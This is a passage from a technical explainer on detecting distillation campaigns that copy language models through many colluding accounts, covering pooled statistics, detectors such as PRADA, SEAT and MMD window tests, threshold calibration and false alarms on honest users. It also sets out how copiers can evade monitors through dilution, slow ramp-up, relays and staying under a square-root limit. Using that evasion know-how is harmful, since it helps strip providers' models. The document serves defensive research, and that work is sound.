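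A colluding account will send an average of 1.5 queries on the topic, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary account. The chance that an ordinary account sends two or more is

$$1 - 0.985^{30} - 30(0.015)(0.985^{29}) \approx 0.074.$$

Two such queries are therefore hardly suspicious. If the provider flagged every account that sent at least two, it would catch about 89 of the 200 colluding accounts, but also about 74,000 out of a million ordinary ones, so fewer than one in 800 flagged accounts would belong to the campaign. Another 43 or so colluding accounts would send no queries on the topic, so no rule based on the topic could identify them individually.

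The picture changes when the provider adds the accounts together. The group sends 6,000 queries, of which 300 concern the topic, while an ordinary group of the same size would be expected to send 90. The standard deviation, which measures how much the ordinary total varies by chance, is

$$\sqrt{6000\times 0.015\times 0.985} \approx 9.4.$$

The group's total of 300 is about 22 standard deviations above the 90 the provider would expect, since (300 − 90)/9.4 ≈ 22. Even an excess of five standard deviations would almost never happen by chance.

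Pooling works because the excess grows in proportion to the number of queries, while chance variation grows only with its square root. If *c* is the topic's share of the campaign's queries, the expected excess in standard deviations is

$$z = \frac{(c-p)\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

Four times as many queries therefore double the strength of the evidence.

| Accounts pooled | Ordinary queries expected on the topic | Campaign queries expected on the topic | Standard deviations above ordinary |
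|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 15 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 75 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 90 | 300 | 22.3 |

The calculation assumes that ordinary users choose their topics independently. This assumption can fail, for example when a homework assignment leads hundreds of students to ask about the same topic in the same week. The ordinary total then varies by much more than 9.4, so the group is less surprising than 22 standard deviations would suggest.

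It also assumes that the provider knew which 200 accounts to examine before looking at their topics, perhaps because they shared payment details. Otherwise, the provider might pick the accounts with the most queries on the topic. Among a million ordinary accounts sending 30 queries each, none of them part of a campaign, the top 200 would together send about 880 queries on the topic. That is almost three times the campaign's total.

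Starting with the content of queries is also a poor way to find all the accounts in a campaign. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a study of how campaigns divide requests among accounts, notes that a content-based alarm usually identifies only a minority of those accounts.

Khilar's experiments support looking across accounts, even though the detectors were not given the group of colluding accounts in advance. Each colluding account sent about as many queries as a typical user. Tests that examined accounts one at a time caught campaigns in at most 1% of weeks, even for the mathematics campaigns that the best test of whole groups usually caught.

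### What the features add to one another

Each feature has ordinary explanations. A busy company may generate more exchanges in a day than a small campaign does in a month. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* warns that high-volume business use can produce some of the same signals as copying. A specialist application, such as an algebra tutor, can have nearly the highest possible lift because its users ask about nothing else. Unrelated developers can send prompts with the same structure because they use the same public template.

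Not every campaign has all three features. In the campaign that OpenAI disrupted in July, accounts sent so few requests on average that the volume from a single account would have revealed very little. But the requests shared a pattern aimed at exposing hidden reasoning, which few ordinary customers try to do. A campaign that collects normal answers to normal questions would have a less distinctive pattern, so the provider would have to rely more on volume and focus.

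High volume, narrow focus and repeated structure often occur together, so multiplying their probabilities can badly underestimate how many customers have all three. A popular algebra tutor, for example, sends a great many queries on one subject, each inside the same instructions. Suppose that 1% of customers have unusually high volume, 2% have an unusually narrow focus and 5% use a widely repeated template. If the features were independent, only one customer in 100,000 would have all three. If half of the high-volume customers are like the algebra tutor, one in 200 does, which is 500 times as many.

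The combination of high volume, narrow focus and repeated structure is much stronger evidence when the accounts appear to be unrelated. If one business owns the accounts, that can explain why they are busy, specialised and alike. When hundreds of accounts with different owners and no known connection share these traits, the similarities must have some other common cause. One operator might control all the accounts, but their owners might also be using the same public tool or working on the same assignment.

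The provider therefore has to check whether the accounts belong to separate customers. Honest users sometimes divide their work too. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* reports that users of open-source programs for accessing language models ask for automatic switching between API keys so that request limits don't interrupt them. An honest small company that does this across several accounts could look like a coordinated group.

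How a group's questions vary might also help separate copiers from heavy users. The security consultant Stafford, in *Anthropic Just Published a Kill Chain for AI Model Theft*, suggests looking for prompts that cover a skill systematically instead of following the needs of a working product. An algebra tutoring product's traffic would follow the school timetable, with many students stuck on the same few exercises, while a training set would spread more evenly over the subject. Stafford doesn't test the idea, and it could mistake people who evaluate models for copiers, because they also want to cover a skill systematically. When Khilar simulated ordinary customers running a mathematics benchmark from three or ten accounts, the detector flagged them about as often as it flagged copying.

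## Building and calibrating a monitor of queries

The builder of a query monitor must decide what it tests, how it turns queries into numbers, which score it computes from them, and how high that score must be to raise an alarm. For years, most researchers tested single accounts, but the newest monitors test the traffic of many accounts together.

### Testing one account at a time

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known single-account detector for image classifiers. People copying these classifiers often had few suitable pictures, so they made more by altering each one in steps of a controlled size. PRADA measures the distance from each new picture to the closest earlier one that came from the same account and that the classifier put in the same class. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for an ordinary customer but cluster at a few values for a copier,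 because a program sets the step size.

Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA discards the extreme ones and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for data that follow a bell curve and lower for data that don't. It raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold. The provider chooses this threshold by running ordinary queries through the detector. On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 and 140 queries without false alarms. It detected a third attack, which began with 5,000 random pictures, after 5,560 queries.

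The right threshold depended heavily on who the honest users were. On a road-sign classifier, one attack went undetected unless the researchers made PRADA more sensitive. At that setting, PRADA raised many false alarms on a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly as it drove closer.

SEAT (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) uses a trained encoder to find very similar pairs of queries within an account, and flags accounts with unusually many of them. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of ordinary accounts on 13 sets of images, according to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026). Copiers who adapted to SEAT needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. That makes copying harder when accounts are scarce, but the reported campaigns already had thousands. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that a copier with enough accounts could get around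 PRADA too.

Neither PRADA nor SEAT works well on text. Liu and colleagues, a different team from the one that compared six copying methods, ran both detectors on queries to language models. PRADA raised alarms on 49.0% of the copiers' query streams and 51.6% of the ordinary users', so its alarms didn't help tell the two groups apart. SEAT flagged 15.0% of copiers and 14.3% of ordinary users. PRADA relies on detecting a step size, which written prompts don't have.

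A more recent detector, described in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also tests single accounts, but compares a batch of each account's latest queries with the classifier's training data. It needed only eight queries per batch to tell pictures of digits from pictures of clothes without error. Two similar collections of small photographs were much harder to separate. Even with 256 queries per batch, the setting that caught 95% of the copier's batches also wrongly flagged 11% of ordinary ones.

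A long batch gives more reliable statistics, while a short one makes it harder for a copier to hide harvesting among innocent-looking queries. Mei and colleagues also had to assume that honest users' queries resemble the training data more than a copier's do. This assumption is reasonable for a classifier that recognises ten kinds of object but makes little sense for a language model trained on text about almost everything, so monitors for language models compare new queries with past traffic instead.

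Methods for detecting groups of accounts, rather than single ones, also began with image classifiers. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how far each query's features, as computed by the protected classifier, were from those of typical training images. Queries generated by the same method deviated in similar ways, so comparing accounts identified colluding ones with over 91% accuracy. A chat model has no fixed classes with typical examples, so a provider can't apply this method to it directly.

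### Testing a window of mixed traffic

Liu and colleagues test a traffic window as a whole, ignoring which account sent each query. The provider stores embeddings of past ordinary queries. When 1,500 new queries have arrived, it embeds them with the same encoder and measures how much the two sets of embeddings differ.

The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that gives 1 for two identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For *m* new queries $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and *n* past ones $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the squared MMD is estimated by

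$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

The score is the average similarity among the new queries, plus the average similarity among the past ones, minus twice the average similarity between new and past. If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the score is close to zero. Liu and colleagues average four kernels whose values fall off with distance at different rates, so the score doesn't depend too much on one choice of scale.

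An invented example shows what happens when a campaign makes up only part of the window. Suppose two ordinary prompts have an average similarity of 0.2, two campaign prompts 0.6, and one of each 0.1. If every new query belongs to the campaign, the expected score is 0.6 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6. If the campaign's share is $\rho$, the expected score works out as

$$\underbrace{0.2(1-\rho)^2+2(0.1)\rho(1-\rho)+0.6\rho^2}_{\text{among new queries}}+\underbrace{0.2}_{\text{among past}}-2\underbrace{\big(0.2(1-\rho)+0.1\rho\big)}_{\text{between new and past}}=0.6\rho^2.$$

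Halving the campaign's share therefore cuts the score to a quarter. This holds for any values of the three similarities, because only the factor 0.6 changes.

The provider sets the threshold without any examples of copying. It draws two random batches of past ordinary queries, computes the MMD between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. The results show how large the MMD gets by chance, and the provider sets the threshold at their 95th percentile.

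Liu and colleagues tested the method on fourteen pairs of attacker and ordinary traffic. Ordinary windows set off the alarm 0.3% of the time.

| Campaign's share of the window | Campaign queries out of 1,500 | Expected score in the invented example | Windows caught in the real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,500 | 0.6 | 100% |
| 25% | 375 | 0.0375 | 100% |
| 10% | 150 | 0.006 | 93.7% |
| 5% | 75 | 0.0015 | 59.0% |

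The false-alarm rate was 0.3%, even though 5% of chance scores exceed the threshold, probably because of averaging. Liu and colleagues compare each new window with 20 batches of past queries and average the results, and the average varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. When they used only one batch per window, the false-alarm rate was 5.3%.

The results vary widely around the average of 59.0%. The test caught every 5% window in which the attacker wrapped each question in a fixed template. In two of the pairs that used text generated from Wikipedia, it caught only 4% of the windows.

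Window size matters even more. On five representative pairs, the test detected 74.4% of the 5% campaigns in windows of 1,500 queries and 1.2% in windows of 100. Chance variation in the score shrinks roughly in proportion to the window size, so with 15 times as many queries, the test can detect a campaign with about a quarter of the share (since √15 ≈ 3.9). However, larger windows take longer to fill, which delays the alarm.

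The choice of encoder also affected the weakest campaigns most. Across five encoders, the detection rate at a 5% share ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%, while the false alarm rate stayed below 2%.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. In thirteen of the fourteen pairs, the ordinary queries came from a single research dataset, such as film reviews, news articles or quiz questions. Real customers' queries are far more varied and change from week to week.

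### Searching for accounts that deviate together

A window test can show that traffic has changed, but it doesn't identify the accounts responsible. Khilar's monitor looks for a group of accounts whose queries differ from recent traffic in the same way. Unlike the window test, it requires a record of which account sent each query.

The monitor first gives every account a topic fingerprint. It uses 300 random patterns, each of which turns a query's embedding into an arrow pointing somewhere on a clock face. Similar queries give arrows in similar directions. For an account with $n_a$ queries whose embeddings are $x_1,\dots,x_{n_a}$, the fingerprint's value for pattern $\omega$ is the sum of its arrows:

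$$\rho_a(\omega)=\sum_{k=1}^{n_a}e^{-\mathrm{i}\,\omega\cdot x_k}.$$

The arrows for 30 queries on one narrow topic add up to a sum close to 30 arrows long, while those for 30 unrelated queries mostly cancel out and leave a sum about √30, or 5.5, arrows long. Since different patterns respond to different topics, the 300 sums together show what the account asks about.

Next, the monitor subtracts the average fingerprint for the same number of queries from the previous four weeks, and adjusts for how much such fingerprints normally vary. An account that asks about popular subjects in the usual proportions then deviates only slightly and randomly. If the whole population becomes interested in an election, the comparison gradually adjusts for that too.

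The monitor then looks for accounts with similar deviations. Khilar's first version gave more weight to larger deviations, which caused a problem. Suppose deviations have just two dimensions, chemistry and mathematics. A student who asks only about chemistry deviates by 8 in chemistry. Two colluding accounts deviate by 3 and 1.5 in mathematics. The second deviates less because it mixes harvesting with ordinary chat. Multiplying each deviation by itself and by each of the others gives this table.

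| | Student | Colluder 1 | Colluder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Colluder 1 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Colluder 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.25 |

The strongest pattern in the table is the student's 64, which isn't evidence of coordination because it compares the student only with itself. Khilar's improved version deletes the diagonal, where each account is compared with itself, which Khilar calls "hollowing" the matrix. It also divides every other entry by the product of the sizes of the two accounts' deviations. The student's row becomes all zeros, and the entry for the two colluders becomes 4.5/(3 × 1.5) = 1, the highest possible value. Fifty colluding accounts would have 1,225 such links. The improved version also removes whatever deviation all the accounts share that week.

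To find the group, the monitor computes the matrix's leading eigenvector, which gives each account a weight in the strongest shared pattern. It then selects the smallest set of accounts that together hold half of the total weight.

Finally, the monitor scores the group *G*. It measures how concentrated the group's queries are on a broad scale, where whole topics count, and on a fine scale, where only near-duplicates do:

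$$T(G)=\log S_{\text{broad}}(G)-\log S_{\text{fine}}(G).$$

Each *S* is about 1 for unrelated queries and rises with concentration. If a group's *S* is 12 on the broad scale and 1.5 on the fine scale, *T* is log 8, or about 2.1. Khilar's idea about duplicates, which led to this score, failed in testing, but the score is useful because a change in ordinary traffic that doubles both *S* values leaves *T* the same. A threshold set on past weeks therefore still works in new ones.

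This monitor is cheap to run. A week of traffic from a few hundred accounts took about 0.2 seconds on one graphics processor.

### Setting the threshold on whole past weeks

When Khilar tested several detectors on WildChat, the thresholds caused more problems than the scores. Khilar treated each anonymised internet address as an account. The first tests covered 24 weeks of conversations that Khilar also used to develop the monitor. In each test, 50 colluding accounts with typical volumes replaced 50 ordinary ones and sent about 1,640 generated mathematics questions a week. Khilar set each detector's threshold using the preceding eight weeks, aiming for 1% false alarms.

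| What the detector scores | Campaigns caught | False alarms | Campaigns caught with false alarms held at exactly 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most suspicious group (first version) | 93% | 0.7% | 80% |
| All accounts together, using fingerprints | 71% | 4.1% | 70% |
| All accounts together, using MMD | 60% | 11.6% | 58% |
| Accounts one at a time | At most 1% | 5.3% | Not reported |

The per-account test raised alarms in 5.3% of campaign-free cases yet caught almost nothing. Both results are possible because Khilar ran each test with and without the campaign, and counted a detection only if the alarm went off with the campaign and not without it.

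The MMD test's 11.6% is almost 40 times the rate that Liu and colleagues measured. They drew their calibration and test windows at random from the same collection of ordinary queries, so the windows differed only by chance. Real weeks also differ because people take up new subjects, a few very unusual users arrive, and the number of active accounts rises or falls. The MMD responds to any difference between new and past queries, so a shift in what honest people ask raises the score just as a campaign does.

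The last column of the table shows that the MMD test could still distinguish many campaigns from ordinary weeks. Khilar calculated those figures in a separate run by choosing each threshold after seeing the test weeks, but a provider has to choose its threshold before seeing them. The group score's main advantage was that its threshold remained accurate from one week to the next.

A provider therefore can't set a threshold once and leave it. When Khilar set one using early weeks of traffic and kept it fixed, alarms went off in 12% of the later weeks that had no campaign.

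A provider that creates artificial ordinary weeks by picking accounts at random from several months of traffic will set the threshold too low. Suppose 30 classmates ask about the same assignment in one week of the year. They form a tight group in real traffic, but the random draw scatters them across the artificial weeks, so the provider never sees how high a homework group can score.

Khilar instead calibrates on whole past weeks and keeps each week's accounts together. The monitor scores every past week as if it were new, comparing it with the four weeks before it. The threshold is the score that only 1% of these past weeks exceed, so it reflects the effects of homework groups, company scripts and passing trends.

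The past traffic used for comparison must also be free of copying. Liu and colleagues tested this by mixing attackers' queries into it. When those queries made up 1% of the past traffic, detection of campaigns making up 5% of new traffic fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. At 10%, the test flagged 93.9% of honest windows but none of the windows that were also 10% attackers' queries, because those matched the past traffic. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping an old, trusted sample alongside the recent one, although a campaign that grows slowly is still hard to catch.

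Confirming that a monitor meets a 1% false-alarm target takes years. Khilar's improved version raised no false alarms in 960 tests, but these came from only 24 weeks, and tests from the same week share that week's trends. If false alarms occurred in 12% of weeks, 24 weeks would still pass without one about 5% of the time (0.88^24 ≈ 0.05). To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, a provider would need 299 weeks without one, or almost six years. In practice, the provider has to accept an uncertain false-alarm rate and check how often reviewers find an innocent explanation for an alarm.

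### The test on 17 unseen weeks

Khilar had made many design choices after seeing results from the same 24 weeks, so those results were probably too optimistic. To get a fairer estimate, Khilar froze the whole procedure, wrote down 13 predictions, and then ran the procedure once on 17 later weeks of WildChat, from May to September 2024. The thresholds came from the 31 weeks before those 17.

The test included two kinds of campaign. In one, all the queries came from a dataset of generated mathematics questions. In the other, half of each account's queries were such questions and half were prompts from real users.

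| Detector | Encoder and number of accounts | False alarms | Generated questions only | Half diluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | MiniLM, 64–252 | 1.8% | 86% | 0% |
| Hollowed | MiniLM, 64–252 | 1.9% | 100% | 57% |
| Hollowed, scoring up to 20 groups | MiniLM, 64–252 | 1.9% | 97% | 0% |
| Hollowed | E5, 64–252 | 0.3% | 100% | 89% |
| Hollowed | MiniLM, 260–469 | 0.5% | 100% | 96% |

All three detectors caught the undiluted campaigns in at least 86% of weeks. Only the hollowed version that scores a single group also caught diluted ones, in 50% to 96% of weeks depending on the encoder, the number of accounts and the random choice of queries. The false-alarm rate in these rows was up to twice the 1% target, so a provider should plan for more false alarms than its target implies.

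Scoring up to 20 groups could catch a campaign that is only the second or third strongest pattern, but it also requires a higher threshold. The detector keeps the highest of the 20 scores, so its score for an ordinary week rises too, and the threshold has to rise with it. On these weeks, the threshold rose above the score of every diluted campaign.

An alarm flags only some of the colluding accounts. In the development weeks, at least 94% of the accounts in the groups that the first version flagged were colluders, but those groups included only 12% to 31% of all colluders. In one of the later tests, the hollowed version flagged about half of the colluders.

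The 50 colluding accounts also made up a large share of all accounts in most of Khilar's tests, between 14% and 50%. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms near the target. The good results therefore apply to small populations, or to a provider that has already narrowed its search.

### How often an alarm is right

Large providers have to search for a small number of colluding accounts among a very large number of honest ones. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 3,500 belong to a campaign, roughly the number Alibaba reportedly used on its busiest day. A test that catches half of them will flag 1,750. If it also flags 1% of the 996,500 honest accounts, that adds 9,965 false alarms, and the share of flagged accounts that really are colluding is

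$$\frac{1{,}750}{1{,}750+9{,}965}\approx 15\%.$$

In general, if a share *b* of accounts collude, and the test has a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f* per account, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b+f(1-b)}.$$

| False-alarm rate per honest account | Honest accounts flagged | Alarms that are right if the test catches half the colluders | Alarms that are right if it catches all of them |
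|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,965 | 15% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 997 | 64% | 78% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95% | 97% |

Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct alarms far more than improving detection does. Doubling the detection rate raises that share from 15% to only 26%, while cutting false alarms to a tenth raises it to 64%. At the 1% false-alarm rate, a provider that suspended every flagged account would suspend almost six honest customers for each colluder.

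The assumption that half the colluders would be caught is generous, because the 3,500 accounts are 0.35% of a million accounts, well below the 2.5% at which Khilar's detectors stopped being usable.

The false-alarm rates of 1.8% and 1.9% in the 17-week test can't go into this table because they are per window of traffic. For a monitor that gives one verdict a week, *b* is the share of weeks that contain a campaign. With 57% detection and 1.9% false alarms, 97% of alarms would be right if half of all weeks contained a campaign, but only 38% if one week in 50 did. A provider of a leading model probably faces some campaign in most weeks, so an alarm that only confirms this isn't very useful. The provider mainly needs to know which accounts to investigate.

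Each false alarm also involves more than one account, because the monitor flags groups. Khilar estimates that the version scoring up to 20 groups would flag about 160 honest accounts a week in a population of 100,000. That is 0.16%, fairly close to the middle row of the table, but the estimate is extrapolated from weeks with fewer than 500 accounts.

The easiest way to make alarms more reliable is to test a group of accounts already under suspicion. If one in ten of them is colluding, and the test catches 50% of colluding accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 85% of the accounts it flags will be colluding, compared with 15% when all million accounts are tested. Queries alone can't identify such a group at this scale, but payment or timing records sometimes can.

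## What query monitoring misses and whom it wrongly flags

A monitor that searches for coordinated accounts finds some every week, because homework assignments and company scripts also make ordinary users' queries alike. A campaign is visible only if it stands out more than that week's most distinctive innocent group. Khilar calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier. It explains why monitors miss some campaigns and flag some honest customers.

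### The limit that ordinary users set

For a monitor that scores groups of accounts, the barrier is the score that the highest-scoring innocent group exceeds in only 1% of weeks without a copying campaign. A monitor with its threshold set at the barrier catches every campaign that scores above it and misses the rest. A provider can measure the barrier from ordinary traffic, without any examples of copying.

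Detection rates for different subjects are consistent with this. The first version of Khilar's monitor caught campaigns of generated programming questions in 62% of the 24 development weeks, compared with 93% for maths. It caught Alpaca's broad mix of tasks in only 1%, the same rate as for random prompts from real users. Programming is probably harder to spot than maths because more ordinary users ask about it.

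The barrier can also change over time. Khilar compared the strongest pattern that accounts shared in a real week with the strongest one after shuffling the same queries among the accounts. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks, so ordinary accounts were barely more coordinated than they would be by chance. In the 17 later weeks, it was 2.22. The first version detected 21% of half-diluted campaigns in the development weeks and none in the later weeks. The hollowed version's detection rate rose slightly, so the ratio alone doesn't determine what a monitor catches.

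A single group of honest users can hide a campaign. In a simulation with 100 accounts querying an image classifier, Khilar added one tight group of honest users to each window, and one family of detectors went from catching every campaign to catching none.

### When an innocent group looks identical

The barrier is most restrictive when innocent users sometimes behave exactly as the campaign does. Suppose that such a group appears in a share π of campaign-free weeks, and that its appearance is unrelated to the rest of the week's traffic. A week with the campaign is then statistically the same as a week with the innocent group, so any test must raise an alarm equally often in both:

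$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{campaign}) = P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{innocent group}).$$

Alarms in weeks with the innocent group are false alarms. They can't exceed the total false-alarm rate α that the provider allows:

$$\pi\cdot P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{innocent group}) \le \alpha.$$

Combining the two lines gives Khilar's bound:

$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{campaign}) \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

With a 1% false-alarm rate and an innocent group that appears in 10% of weeks, the test can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time. In 1,000 campaign-free weeks, the innocent group would appear in 100, and the provider would allow only ten false alarms. Even if all ten fell in those 100 weeks, the test would flag the behaviour the group shares with the campaign only one time in ten.

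The proof makes no assumption about how the test works, so the bound holds even with a better encoder or more computing power. The provider could tolerate more false alarms, but to catch this campaign 90% of the time, it would have to accept them in at least 9% of campaign-free weeks. It could also use other evidence in which the two groups differ, such as payment records. If the innocent group appears in fewer than 1% of weeks, the bound no longer limits detection.

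Real groups are rarely identical, and a small difference lets evidence build up over time. Let *D* be the KL divergence between the monitor's weekly scores with and without the campaign. This is the measure introduced earlier for comparing a student's probabilities with its teacher's. If the weeks are independent and the campaign continues, the best possible test needs on average about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

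weeks to detect it. At α = 1%, that is about five weeks when *D* is 1 and 46 weeks when *D* is 0.1. Imperfect imitation therefore delays detection without ruling it out, though a copier may have finished by then.

### Copying that stays close to ordinary traffic

A copier could try to keep its queries so close to ordinary traffic that the evidence never builds up. Khilar calculated how many useful queries this would allow. Suppose a share *p* of ordinary queries concern the skill that the copier wants. Among *n* ordinary queries, about *pn* would be useful anyway. If the campaign sends *m* more useful queries than that, the total evidence against it is approximately

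$$\frac{m^2}{2p(1-p)\,n}.$$

To stay hidden, the campaign must keep this total below ln(1/α), which gives

$$m \le \sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)}.$$

This is a square-root law, because the permitted excess grows only with the square root of the number of queries, as chance variation does.

In WildChat, 1.48% of queries were useful for a maths campaign. At that rate, a campaign sending 1,640 queries a week would send about 291 useful ones among its 19,680 queries over twelve weeks. Under the square-root law, it could send about 51 more without being detected. Running for four times as long would only double that excess, to about 103.

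The limit is much less restrictive for a common skill. If 40% of ordinary queries concerned programming, 7,872 programming queries would look normal, and the same formula would allow another 209, for a total of 8,081.

The calculation also assumes an ideal monitor that already knows which accounts to watch. Real monitors are far weaker. Campaigns that sent many more useful queries than the law allows still escaped every detector in Khilar's tests.

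### Benchmark runs and other false alarms

Khilar tested whether the monitor flags honest customers who run a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for measuring a model's ability. When groups of 3 or 10 accounts worked through the GSM8K maths problems, the first version of the monitor flagged them in 79% to 80% of the development weeks, about as often as it caught real copying campaigns. Results on the later weeks were similar, except that the hollowed version usually did not flag the smaller group.

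| Detector | Copying campaign (generated maths questions) | Benchmark run from 10 accounts | Benchmark run from 3 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| Hollowed | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Hollowed, scoring up to 20 groups | 97% | 97% | 93% |

The hollowed version probably missed most of the smaller runs because it relies on links between accounts, and three accounts form only three pairs, while ten accounts form 45.

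These detectors respond to a coordinated change of topic, whatever its purpose. The first version flagged campaigns of human-written maths questions in 94% of weeks, compared with 79% for generated ones. It flagged runs of MMLU, a benchmark that covers many school and university subjects, in only 2% to 7% of weeks.

Query monitoring can wrongly flag researchers and evaluation firms, because their work produces the patterns that monitors look for. An evaluator sends a fixed list of questions about one skill, puts each question in the same template and may repeat it to see how much the answers vary. The evaluator also saves the answers, as a copier does. The two differ in how they use the answers afterwards, which a provider can't tell from the queries. Firms that test one unusual skill are more likely to be flagged than those that run broad exams.

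An evaluator could reduce the risk by telling the provider in advance and using accounts that clearly belong to one organisation. But some independent tests are useful only if the provider doesn't know about them, since it could otherwise treat the tester's accounts differently. A provider that wants outside scrutiny therefore has a reason not to suspend flagged accounts automatically.

Real traffic contains groups like these. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* describes an hour of logs from Chutes, a public platform for running AI models. Sixteen accounts each sent exactly 273 requests at the same moments, with each account querying a different model. This pattern fits a program that sends every benchmark question to many models at once, though the logs don't record who ran it.

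The usefulness of an alarm depends largely on how many innocent groups there are for each campaign. If a detector flags both equally readily and innocent groups are ten times as common, only one alarm in eleven concerns a campaign. If they are a hundred times as common, about one in a hundred does. Only a provider can measure this ratio, because outsiders can't tell which groups in a log are innocent.

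A single enthusiastic user can also resemble a copier. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) compares a session of illicit distillation with one by a heavy but honest user, such as a diligent person teaching themselves a subject, and finds the two hard to tell apart on more than half of the features it lists. It concludes that no single indicator is decisive and that a provider has to collect sessions over many days.

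There is little public data on wrongful bans. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans between July and December 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans on appeal, equal to about 3% of the appeals. These figures cover bans for every reason, not only distillation. They also don't show what share of bans were mistaken, because some wrongly banned customers never appeal and reviewers can reject a valid appeal.

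### Campaigns that monitors miss

Anthropic reported in February that the campaigns it found were unusual in volume, structure and focus. A campaign without those features would have been less likely to appear in a report, so the published cases can't show how much copying goes unnoticed.

A large provider's first difficulty is that colluding accounts are rare. Khilar kept a campaign fixed at 50 accounts and 1,640 maths questions while increasing the number of honest accounts around it.

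| Total accounts | Colluding share | Caught by the first version | Caught by the version scoring up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

When Khilar gave the first version of the detector a list of the colluding accounts, their score passed the threshold at every population size, so the campaign's signal was still present. When the detector had to find the accounts itself, it picked the wrong ones because groups of innocent accounts formed stronger patterns.

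Khilar chose the thresholds in the last column after seeing the test traffic, so those results don't amount to a solution. With thresholds set in advance, the best version had false alarms in 5% of campaign-free windows, five times the target. The larger populations also combined accounts from different weeks, which removed much of the coordination that makes real weeks difficult. For these reasons, Khilar found no usable detector at shares of 2.5% or less. Fifty colluding accounts among 100,000 would be a share of 0.05%.

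Dividing the population into small batches doesn't help. When each batch contained one colluding account, every detector failed in all 352 tests. Most of Khilar's tests also left out accounts with fewer than ten queries in the week, so they provide little evidence about campaigns spread as thinly as the one OpenAI described in July.

Another difficulty with relays is that they forward requests that real people wrote. If a relay's accounts behave exactly like those of ordinary users, a matching innocent group is present every week. Then π is 1 and the bound on detection falls to α, so the monitor catches the relay no more often than it raises false alarms.

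Relays may not meet that condition. One account might mix many people's conversations, or carry only requests the operator considers valuable. If DeepSeek selected customers by their coding tools, as Anthropic alleges, that could leave a pattern. Khilar did not simulate relays and calls simulating them the most important open experiment.

Correctly identifying a relay doesn't show that a given request was made for training. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes relays that serve professors, students, developers and hobbyists in China, some of whom pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Some relays can charge so little partly because they sell their users' saved exchanges to companies that build models.

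A company that buys such exchanges, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, sends the provider no queries. The people who wrote the prompts wanted the answers for themselves, so the prompts' subjects and wording don't reflect the buyer's training plans. A query monitor might find the relay, but it can't detect the sale or identify the buyer.

A copier who collects only a few answers leaves little traffic to detect. Qwen2.5-0.5B needed a hundred questions for its full gain in maths, and a person studying one subject diligently could ask that many in a week. Selecting a small training set can still create a lot of traffic, as it did for s1, but only if the copier also sends the rejected questions to the teacher.

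Copiers can also benefit before a monitor catches them. Khilar estimated how much SmolLM2 would have learned by the time a monitor first detected a campaign of 1,640 maths questions a week. The alarm typically came in the first week, but by then SmolLM2 had gained 8.8 percentage points, more than half of the 15.9 it gained from 10,000 pairs. The same alarm rule also raised a false alarm within 16 weeks in a quarter of campaign-free runs on the later weeks. Under a stricter rule, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, detection took three weeks for the first version, and SmolLM2 had gained 12.7 points by then. Banning the accounts stops further collection, but the copier keeps the answers it already has.

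The hardest problem to fix is that past traffic may already contain the campaign. Khilar tested a campaign that had been growing during the eight weeks before the test. On the later set of weeks, the hollowed version caught it 32% of the time, compared with 98% when the same campaign began suddenly. Detection fell from 80% to 2% for the first version, and from 89% to zero for the version that scores up to 20 groups.

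A longer history gives little protection, because once more than 1% of past windows contain the campaign, those windows can set a 1% threshold. Eight such weeks would fall to 1% of the history only after 800 weeks, or about 15 years. In the development weeks, comparing new traffic with an old, fixed sample raised the first version's detection from 12% to 44%, but it also raised false alarms to 5.2%.

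When attackers' queries made up just 5% of past traffic, Liu and colleagues' test flagged 63% of honest windows but only 0.3% of windows with the same share of attackers' queries. American agencies date Chinese distillation campaigns to at least late 2024, so a provider that builds its first monitor now may have no recent traffic it can trust to be clean.

### What evasion costs the copier

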